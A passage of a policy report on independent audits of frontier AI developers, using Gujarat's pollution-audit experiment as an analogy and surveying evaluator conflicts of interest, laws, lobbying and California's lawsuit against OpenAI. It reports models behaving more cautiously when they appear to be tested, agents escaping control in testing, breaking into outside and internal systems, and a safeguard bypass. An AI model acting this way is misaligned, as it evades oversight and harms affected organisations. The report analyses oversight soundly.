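3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
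4. In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old rules, which made the following comparison possible.

| Measure | Old rules | New rules |
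|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| How much more often auditors than back-checks found a pollutant within the limit | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Average understatement of pollution by auditors | 0.30 standard deviations | 0.09 standard deviations |

Under the old rules, auditors reported too many particulates (soot and dust from the boiler chimney) at only 7% of plants, while back-checks found too many at 59%. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain the whole improvement, because audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules.

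The plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old rules. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. The effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance, and so was the 2.7-percentage-point rise in the share of readings within the legal limit. A few very dirty plants under the old rules also accounted for much of the average reduction, which shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings.

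The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, probably because they faced the greatest risk of severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in over 70% of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when it was less than one and a half times the limit.

Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, and the plant pays a fixed fee. The experimenters belong to the research network J-PAL, whose *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports a 28% fall in emissions of air and water pollutants combined. The published results support that claim much better for water than for air.

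### What carries over to AI

The finding most likely to carry over is that the same auditors told the truth more often once their clients could no longer choose, pay or dismiss them. The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses mattered, but that comparison was not randomised.

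Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on each other. If nobody checks the readings, a plant can bribe even a well-paid auditor. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency can still win auditors business despite the checks. A common fund for AI evaluators might therefore achieve little on its own.

Back-checks would be harder to arrange in AI. An auditor who gains 10,000 rupees by shading a report, with a 20% chance of a back-check, still profits on average unless being caught costs more than 50,000 rupees. Gujarat's auditors took many readings a year, so they were checked often. At the same rate, an AI evaluator that completed two long reviews a year would be checked only once every two and a half years on average. The second evaluator would also need as much access as the first. Two honest evaluators may disagree because a model can answer the same question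 differently each time, so back-checks suit test scores and incident counts better than a judgement that a risk is "low".

Gujarat's plants knew the date of each audit in advance and could run their cleaning equipment for the day. AI models may also behave differently when they are tested. Krywko describes an experiment in which Transluce kept a model's tasks the same and changed only the person it appeared to be talking to. The models tended to be more cautious when that person seemed to work for an AI company, although the effects were small on average. A model may treat an evaluator who uses a company laptop as an employee, so embedded evaluators should repeat some tests under other identities, much as auditors make unannounced visits.

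Gujarat's legal setting was also very different. The court-ordered scheme required plants to admit an auditor, and the regulator could have their electricity cut off. AI evaluators mostly enter by invitation, and accurate reports may have less effect when no official is ready to act on them. Many of Gujarat's auditors were inventing data before the experiment. Nobody has shown anything similar about AI evaluators, so there is probably less dishonesty for the same reforms to correct.

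### METR, Accenture and Goodfire

METR takes no payment for its assessments, but developers give it access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. It could therefore lose more than one review if it fell out with a developer. Its list of model evaluations since 2023 has 15 entries, 12 of them partnerships with the developer. The other three concern DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese open-weight models that METR could test without permission.

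METR hasn't always had control over its text, even when it took no money. It evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 without payment in September 2026, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final version, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR had even less control over its early work on GPT-4 and Claude. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that confidentiality agreements covered that work and that METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found. METR asked people not to call the work an audit.

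That request matters because an evaluator can help a company even without softening its findings, if the public mistakes a limited test for supervision. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, an essay by a critic who fears that AI could cause human extinction, argues that evaluation work has ended up helping the AI companies. Better funding would not answer this objection, but evaluators can partly answer it by stating clearly what they did not examine, as METR often does.

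Accenture has closer commercial ties to the company it will examine. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay directly for the work, which Accenture's subsidiary Faculty will lead. Accenture and Anthropic have been partners since December 2025 and have a business group that they run together. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Even if Faculty's staff are scrupulous, Accenture could lose business if they reported a finding that damaged Anthropic. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for funding evaluators are unsettled and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

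Goodfire has ties to two developers. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported, on the day OpenAI announced the evaluation agreements, that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire. The talks took place in the summer, while OpenAI was investigating its security incidents, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese summary of that report. The price under discussion was more than four times Goodfire's February valuation of $1.25 billion. Anthropic invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025.

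No sale followed, because Goodfire's managers thought it might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers. That plan gives Goodfire a reason to protect its reputation with OpenAI's rivals. But a buyer that once discussed $5 billion might return, so Goodfire's owners also have a reason to stay on good terms with it. This conflict would matter more if Goodfire were publicly judging OpenAI's safety, but its main task is to help OpenAI's researchers find faults.

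A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, Tom's Guide reports. METR meets that standard and Accenture does not. Whether Goodfire meets it depends on how much else it sells to OpenAI. But this rule would still allow an evaluator to get all its revenue from one developer's assessment fees, and it would not address a nonprofit's fear of losing access.

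AEF-1, the standard that Transluce will follow at OpenAI, addresses some of these pressures through disclosure. Readers can discount a finding if the evaluator worked under tight restrictions, though the restrictions remain. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group chaired by Transluce's head of governance, Conrad Stosz, issued the standard. That connection is a good reason to have somebody else check how evaluators apply it.

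### Changing who pays and who chooses

Charitable donations have paid for much of the independent assessment of AI so far. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* considers them too small and unpredictable, and proposes that frontier companies pool money in an AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, would bring the founding members together and provide the first money. If five companies paid equal shares, a company angry with an evaluator could threaten only a fifth of the evaluator's income from the fund.

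A funding pool protects evaluators from pressure from a single company, but not from the whole industry. The Frontier Model Forum belongs to the developers, and its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes how members carry out outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves them plenty of discretion. If the forum also chose who received the money, evaluators would have reason to avoid upsetting developers in general. Public money would avoid this problem, and government institutes can work with classified information, but they are expensive to run and much of the expertise is in private companies. A government that wants its own AI industry to win may also prefer favorable findings.

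Gujarat's current system suggests that companies can pay for audits as long as they can't choose the auditor. A version for AI might work like this:

1. An independent body lists qualified evaluators, the subjects they know and their commercial ties.
2. Each developer pays a fixed charge, which might rise with the compute it uses.
3. The body excludes evaluators with conflicts of interest and draws one at random from the rest.
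4. The evaluator settles its questions and methods with the body, after hearing the developer's concerns about secrets.
5. A second evaluator repeats part of the work, and the body takes the result into account in later assignments.

Evaluators should not be randomly reassigned too often. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year where an auditor needs a long time to understand a client. A frontier developer's training and monitoring systems are surely harder to learn than a textile plant. The body assigning them would also have to choose among evaluators with the same specialism, since a biosecurity group can't replace a team that studies deception.

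Licensing is meant to guarantee competence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the White House Accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may conduct them or what independence requires. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties before work starts, and independent review of the assessors' work. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from such a rule, but she is right about the gap. The auditors who falsified readings in Gujarat all had certificates, so a licence, or a place on a state's register, would help only if somebody checked the work and took the licence away from bad auditors.

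Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, proposes grading AI audits. He founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to set standards for auditing AI, and published a plan with colleagues at 27 other institutions. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* summarises the plan's eight principles, which include independence, rigour, access to information and continuous monitoring. The plan also defines four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1, an audit of a system over a limited period, to AAL-4, continuous verification that should hold up even against attempts to deceive the auditor.

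These grades describe how thorough an audit is, while the scale of acceptance describes how easily the company can escape one. METR's six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack would probably earn only the lowest grade, however good the researchers were.

Grades could discourage companies from restricting auditors' access. A company that refused to show its training records would get a lower grade, and customers or officials could ask why. The effect depends on whether they care about the difference between AAL-1 and AAL-3, and on who awards the grade. An auditor that needs the company's goodwill could be generous with the grade as well as with the findings.

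### Scarce staff, expertise and secrets

All these remedies need more evaluators than now exist. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that METR's six people at Anthropic cannot audit a frontier lab. He points out that large banks get teams of resident examiners and rotating staff. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs expertise to match every role in the development team. By that standard, no current evaluator could audit a whole developer. But a small team can examine one important claim well, and even Krell would rather have the six people than nobody.

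Scarcity both strengthens and weakens an evaluator's independence. A developer that falls out with METR has few credible replacements, which gives METR some bargaining power. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors in a concentrated market may have more reputation to lose, though they add that recent American history shows reputation isn't enough without oversight. But evaluators also have only a handful of frontier developers to examine.

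One measure under discussion in October would make this worse. Reuters reports that it would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. It is meant to protect trade secrets, but an organisation that may work for only one developer can hardly afford to lose that client. Applying the ban only to individual researchers would protect most of those secrets and leave their employer free to work for other developers.

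Independent expertise is also scarce, because many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for the companies that build them. A ban on anyone with past ties would exclude Brundage. A more sensible rule would ban current shareholdings and make former employees wait before examining their old company. Desai suggests combining technical evaluators with assurance professionals, who know less about models but have long experience of testing whether a company's controls work.

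The security objection is serious because each outsider with access to model weights or training methods is another possible source of a leak. The privacy problem that Bucknall and colleagues describe is mutual. Evaluators need to keep their tests secret, because a developer that saw them in advance could train its model to pass them. Some precautions reduce independence only slightly, such as requiring evaluators to use company machines that never leave the building.

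Another proposal from the October talks is for the developer's employees to watch embedded evaluators at work. That would do much more harm, because it would discourage frank conversation even more than the rules for Apollo's interviews do. The risk of leaks justifies strict control over where weights and code can go, but it is a much weaker reason to control whom evaluators may talk to or what they may conclude.

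## What do laws and accords require, and how have developers responded to them?

Evaluators work at OpenAI and Anthropic by agreement, and either company could let its agreement lapse. A law could give outsiders a right of access that no developer can cancel, but most of the laws that apply to frontier developers in early December 2026 only require them to describe their own precautions and report accidents. The table also includes a voluntary code, a voluntary accord and a bill that Congress has not passed. A dash marks a term that remains unclear.

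| Instrument | Who it covers | Main demands | From | Penalty | Must an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Companies that offer such models in the EU, with heavier duties for the most capable | Documentation and a copyright policy; for the most capable, risk tests and incident reports | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Not routinely, but the European Commission can order an evaluation |
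| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign it | Detailed ways of meeting the Act's duties | August 2025 | None of its own | Yes for the most capable models, with exceptions |
| California SB 53 | Mainly frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report incidents | January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | AI auditors | A process for validating auditors | Signed October 2026 | — | They concern who may audit |
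| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Annual independent audit | 2028 | — | Yes |
| White House Accord | Six companies that signed it | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | December 2026 to January 2027 | None | Yes, but only by promise |
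| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Frontier developers, with heavier duties for larger ones | Safety framework, incident reports and audits | Mostly a year after enactment | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Yes |

### Companies that write their own rules

Under SB 53, a developer writes its own safety framework, deciding which risks to test for and what to do about them, and the state can fine it for breaking that framework. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, says in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

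The Midas Project, Johnston's group, accuses OpenAI of violating SB 53. In May 2026, OpenAI published the framework that the law requires, promising to assess each new model for four dangers (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and to assign it one of three risk tiers for each. The group found no tiers in the published safety documents for the preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

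OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" it had complied. It had tested the models under an older internal policy, its Preparedness Framework, and said the May document explains how its practices align with legal requirements. This answer is more convincing for cyberattacks, which the older policy covers, than for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the policy does not cover. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, in which case the dispute is about what it had to publish. If it never assigned them, it is hard to see how it followed its framework.

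Under SB 53, the maximum fine for three violations would be $3 million, or about 0.006% of what OpenAI has committed to spend on compute for 2026. The embarrassment might harm the company more than the fine. The law also gives cautious developers a reason to promise less, because a developer that promises forty tests and skips two has broken the law, while one that promises ten vague "assessments" and carries them out has not.

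The EU's law has much larger penalties. For a company with $100 billion in annual revenue, 3% of turnover would be $3 billion, or 3,000 times SB 53's maximum for a single violation. The European Commission can also demand information, evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model that poses a serious risk. That last power is the closest measure in force to level 4 for reversible control on the scale of acceptance.

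The Act leaves many details to the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show in another way that it complies with the Act. Under the Code's safety chapter, signatories should have qualified outside evaluators test their most capable models. A company can skip this if the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. Because such evaluators are currently scarce, the second exception could apply quite often.

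None of the laws in force requires a developer to get outside approval before releasing a model. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute had already found a way around its safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute was unable to verify the final version properly, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

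### What a legal right to audit would look like

Illinois is the only state so far to require safety audits, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's analysis, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). California's new laws on auditors address the lack of an agreed standard for who is qualified, but they don't require developers to hire an auditor.

The most detailed plan is a federal bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on 23 July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two kinds of audit to answer different questions.

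The first type of audit would check whether a developer had followed its own framework. It would apply every year to any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, in the past three years, has earned over $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The auditor would get timely access to all the records, systems and staff it reasonably needs. The developer could require the auditor to inspect material on its premises and forbid copying, but it could not make payment depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

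The second audit would assess whether the framework is good enough. It would apply to developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. All five dominant developers would probably meet those thresholds. Each would have to hire a verifier licensed by the Department of Commerce, which would monitor the company continuously and report at least every six months. The government and the company would receive the report at the same time, so the company could not negotiate changes before officials saw it. The audit would also cover internal deployment.

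The bill deals with some of the conflicts of interest described earlier, but it leaves the most important one in place: a company would still choose its own auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there. A company could not hire an annual auditor if either had a financial interest in the other, so Anthropic could not use Goodfire, in which it invested. The bill's main defence against lenient verifiers is that a verifier loses its licence if a developer's safeguards prove inadequate, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy. Verifiers therefore have good reason to put their doubts in writing, but perhaps also to list every conceivable doubt.

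Verifiers would apply a permissive standard. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each. A model with a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage has an expected damage of $50 billion, so on a literal reading its safeguards would pass if its anticipated benefits were worth $60 billion. The people who might suffer the damage need not share in the benefits. The Department of Commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks and audits, and how permissive the system was in practice would depend largely on how strict those requirements were.

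The thresholds also have gaps. Transformer reported in April that Project Prometheus, Jeff Bezos's AI company, was close to raising $10 billion. A laboratory with that much money but no sales would be exempt from both audits, because each applies only to companies that meet a revenue threshold as well as a spending one. It would still have to report serious incidents, and to publish a safety report if it released a frontier model.

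The Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a model that took 10^26 operations two years earlier with about 1.25 × 10^25, too few for the bill to apply. The leading developers would still be covered because they use more and more compute, but companies two years behind them might have models with the abilities that worry legislators today.

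Under the bill, companies could remove trade secrets and details of their safeguards from published reports, but would have to describe and justify each redaction. The bill is unclear about whether the government would receive unredacted audits. One clause gives the government only the redacted version of an annual audit, while another requires the company to send an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions. According to an unofficial summary, PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026), reports by licensed verifiers would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the verifiers would have broad immunity from lawsuits.

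If the bill passed, both audits would be at level 4. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, and legislators were still debating mandatory audits in mid-November. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses.

### An accord with dates but no penalties

The White House took a lighter approach. On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

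1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They should also prevent models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator does the same.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

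The Accord created no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The Accord leaves open whether Congress should eventually turn the promises into law.

On 3 December, officials and the six companies agreed on a timetable, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. Minimum standards for those controls should be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have the board committee meet by the same date.

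These are deadlines for starting work, and none of them covers the auditor's first report or the publication of one. A company that hires an auditor on December 31 will have met its deadline, but the auditor will have had at most a month to work when the board committee first meets. ITPro reported that OpenAI already counts its agreements with four evaluators towards the Accord.

The Accord could still have legal consequences. Consumer-protection law generally forbids companies to mislead the public, so a signatory that advertised an independent audit and never arranged one might face a claim for deception. The companies' plan to meet regularly and set standards could also raise antitrust problems, since competitors generally may not agree to restrict what they produce. Crowell & Moring notes that private plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

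### Where the companies stood

SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, was much stricter than SB 53. It would have required developers to undergo annual outside audits from 2026 and to be able to shut a model down completely. Companies could have been liable if they failed to take reasonable care and their model caused a disaster. The legislature passed the bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, partly because it focused on the largest models regardless of how people used them. The table compares the five developers' positions on the bill with their later choices.

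| Developer | SB 1047 (2024) | EU Code of Practice (2025) | SB 53 (2025) | White House Accord (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Signed | Asked for other ways to comply | Signed |
| Anthropic | Cautious support after amendments | Signed | Endorsed | Signed |
| Google | Opposed | Signed | — | Signed |
| Meta | Opposed | Refused | — | Signed |
| SpaceXAI (then xAI) | Musk supported it | Signed the safety chapter only | — | Signed |

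All five companies accepted the only instrument in the table that has no penalty and no legal backing. Three opposed the bill with early mandatory audits and new liability. SB 53 passed a year later without an audit requirement, although the legislature had considered one that would have started in 2030. On this evidence, developers generally support weak duties more readily than strong ones.

Anthropic is a partial exception. It first asked for changes to SB 1047, including a limit on the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Legislators adopted some of these changes, which helped to weaken the bill, but it still included yearly audits. Amodei then gave it cautious support, writing to Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Anthropic was also the first major developer to endorse SB 53, an easier step because the company already published a safety framework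 and risk assessments.

In 2024, OpenAI argued that California's SB 1047 would slow innovation and drive talent out of the state, and that the federal government should set such rules. A year later, it asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as complying with the state's rules if they had signed the EU Code or a testing agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had signed both. This would have spared developers some duplicate paperwork, but the federal testing agreements are voluntary, so a company could have met a legal duty through an agreement it was free to end.

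By September 2026, OpenAI was calling for mandatory national rules. Forlini reports that Altman also asked for government help in arranging a treaty with China to slow AI development. A general appeal for regulation commits a company to little until it names the text it would accept. If OpenAI supported the FRONTIER Act's six-monthly audits, that would be much stronger evidence that it accepts outside control than its support for federal rules in general, especially if it kept supporting the audits after states had won the right to set stricter rules.

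Meta refused to sign the EU Code, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta has a point on outside evaluation, because the Act requires companies to test their most capable models and the Code adds that outsiders should do some of the testing. But Meta must still comply with the Act, and the Commission has said that companies outside the Code may receive more requests for information. xAI objected mainly to the copyright rules. It signed the chapter that contains the outside evaluations, so opposition to outside evaluation is less likely to explain its absence from METR's joint report this spring.

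Google signed the Code but warned that it might slow AI in Europe. Signing gives a company a clearer way to comply with a law it must obey anyway, so the fact that three of the five companies signed is weaker evidence of enthusiasm than it seems.

Nvidia, the Accord's sixth signatory, opposes slowing AI development, but it may view audits quite differently. The Accord does not require anyone to build less. Most of Nvidia's revenue comes from data centres, so a slowdown would directly threaten its sales, while a yearly inspection of its customers' models would hardly affect those sales.

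### Money in politics

The companies have spent much more on politics since 2025. Transformer reports that Anthropic spent $1.56 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, up 333% in a year, and OpenAI spent $1 million, up 82%. Based on those growth rates, Anthropic spent about $360,000 in the same quarter of 2025, less than OpenAI's $550,000 or so, but it now spends about 50% more than OpenAI. The whole industry reportedly spent $20 million in the first quarter of 2026.

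Political committees have far larger budgets. Leading the Future, which opposes strict state regulation of AI, raised about $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who donated personally. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Yet OpenAI welcomed the act when the governor signed an amended version in December 2025. Brockman's donations don't prove that OpenAI's statement was insincere, but the money discouraged other legislators more than the statement encouraged them.

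Meta set up its own committees in 2025 and committed tens of millions of dollars to state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safety rules. Transformer criticised the group for not disclosing all its donors, and quoted a critic, Zachary Jones, who complained that it had backed moderate Democrats against progressives who also wanted comprehensive AI regulation.

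Companies on both sides may be pursuing their own advantage. Anthropic markets itself as the careful developer, and rules that make every developer careful would cost it less than they would cost a company starting from nothing. But the frontier laws seem unlikely to burden mainly small rivals, because SB 53's heavier duties start at $500 million in revenue, and the FRONTIER Act's strictest audit at $5 billion over three years. Anthropic and its most important competitors are above both thresholds.

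### Conflicting state rules

Companies that want federal law to override state law usually warn that they will otherwise face fifty different sets of rules. OpenAI and Google asked the White House for such an override in March 2025. Anthropic publicly opposed a proposal that year to block state AI laws for ten years, and the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. When a similar proposal was attached to a defence bill that autumn, 36 state attorneys general objected, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025).

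State laws on frontier developers conflict less than the companies suggest. SB 53 normally allows 15 days to report a critical incident and the RAISE Act allows 72 hours, so a developer that reports to both states within 72 hours meets both deadlines. New York's governor also insisted on amendments that brought the RAISE Act closer to SB 53. Illinois adds an audit that the other two states neither require nor forbid. Developers must meet the strictest state's requirements, which may be expensive, but they can comply with all three laws.

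The complaint is more convincing for AI laws in general. States also regulate chatbots for children, automated hiring and medical advice, often with different definitions of the same terms. A start-up that sells a hiring tool in thirty states could struggle to comply with thirty definitions. A federal override of all state AI laws would help that start-up, but it would also free the largest developers from frontier rules they could follow fairly easily.

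The disagreement in 2026 has been over what Congress should offer in exchange for overriding state AI laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that would have frozen those laws for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could override all three state laws on frontier developers. In return, the draft contained federal rules on transparency, incident reports, whistleblowers and independent verifiers, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains.

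Obernolte and Trahan developed the FRONTIER Act from that draft. Nat Purser, who had criticised the June version, praised the new bill for its "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement that Capitol Releases published. The bill would also let state attorneys general receive companies' incident reports and sue over violations. A developer worried only about conflicting rules could accept this role for the states, since the rules would be the same everywhere, but would prefer the June draft if it mainly wanted fewer people able to sue it.

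### Innovation and China

The argument that regulation slows innovation was strongest against SB 1047, because liability for disasters might have made companies hold back a model. It is weaker against SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act's annual audit, because neither requires a developer to wait for an inspection before releasing a model. Under the bill, a developer could publish its safety report on the day it released the model.

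The bill could, however, delay some releases in other ways. Verifiers would recommend corrective action, federal rules would determine when it was mandatory, and the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the transparency and annual audit requirements. An unfavourable finding could therefore have consequences for a developer beyond the audit fee. Companies have a better argument against these powers than against the paperwork, but these powers are also the part of the bill most likely to change what companies do.

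Competition with China is the objection most likely to persuade American politicians. A Chinese developer with no American office may ignore an American fine, and people can run its open-weight models without its help. Chinese companies could catch up if only American ones had to stop training for six months. But an audit alongside normal work would slow the leading developers very little, because they already spend so much.

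The safety of American models may also matter for that competition. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, told a Senate hearing in April that the winner of an AI race between the two countries would be the AI. Altman's proposed treaty addresses the same problem, because a limit on both countries would remove much of the reason to refuse a limit on one. The treaty would need a way to verify that each side complied, which would mean letting outsiders see far more than any company or government now allows.

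### Investigations in Brussels and Washington

The European Commission gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026 and has begun with the mildest of them, requests for information. These requests are useful because the Commission can fine a company for a false or incomplete answer, and can obtain records that an invited evaluator might never see.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices, has opened an investigation of the whole industry. Such inquiries can take years, according to Myrow (2026), *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*. The Commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials charged with keeping America ahead in AI and consulting the companies about its risks. He is therefore investigating companies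 whose success he is supposed to promote, though he may be able to do both jobs fairly.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta, whose office also has a say in OpenAI's corporate structure, sued the company over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. It was the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks, according to CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*.

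California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two older laws rather than directly on SB 53. One forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta argues that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, when it had removed some safeguards for testing and missed signs that agents were escaping. The other law covers public nuisances, which are activities that harm or endanger a community. Factories that polluted rivers were typical targets of such claims, and Bonta says unsafe AI testing likewise endangers anyone with an internet-connected computer.

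OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These cases were self-reported and were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Some may have been trivial, but in June an agent got into an Australian government website with health statistics. In another incident, agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

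Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct. He is also seeking $2,500 from each defendant per violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI organisations named in the suit, the total would be only $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted every customer who saw a misleading statement. Either way, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably affect the company more than the fines.

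OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He is right that the problem is widespread. Mascellino notes that Anthropic has reported four cases of Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta has disclosed a similar incident. But Pusateri's reply does not address the claim that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards, and nobody has accused another developer's agents of an attack on the scale of the one on Hugging Face.

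The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has told the state. Bonta says the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents. Pusateri denies stonewalling and says OpenAI has briefed Bonta's office several times. OpenAI has also published technical reports and independent ones, and in September it adopted a policy of disclosing incidents even when their importance is uncertain. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can give many briefings and still withhold the records an investigator would need to check them.

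The case shows how a public assurance can become a legal duty even when no AI law imposes one. That may encourage developers to keep their promises or to make fewer. No court has yet ruled on Bonta's allegations. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the case might produce a fuller account of what happened, because each side can demand documents from the other. Much of that record could stay private if OpenAI and the state settle before trial.

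## Does competition restrain the leading developers, and do they leave room for it?

A customer that distrusts OpenAI can turn to a rival without waiting for the outcome of California's lawsuit. The leading developers therefore have to worry about losing business, but they can weaken that threat because they also sell to their rivals, rent computers from them and buy companies that their rivals depend on.

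### How close the rivals are

OpenAI's GPT-4 and its updates held first place on Arena from spring 2023 until March 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook them. Top models have since held first place for less time. Claude Opus 5.5 led the Artificial Analysis index by one point in October 2026 and lost first place the next month to another Anthropic model, so the leading company stayed the same. The gap between suppliers matters more to customers than their order, because a business can credibly threaten to leave when the gap is only one point.

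Open-weight models also limit the leading developers, since they trail the best closed models by only about four months on average. A developer that charges too much for a given level of ability can expect a substitute fairly soon, and nobody can cut off a customer that runs its own copy. But the customer needs chips to run that copy, and during those four months it has no open alternative for its hardest tasks.

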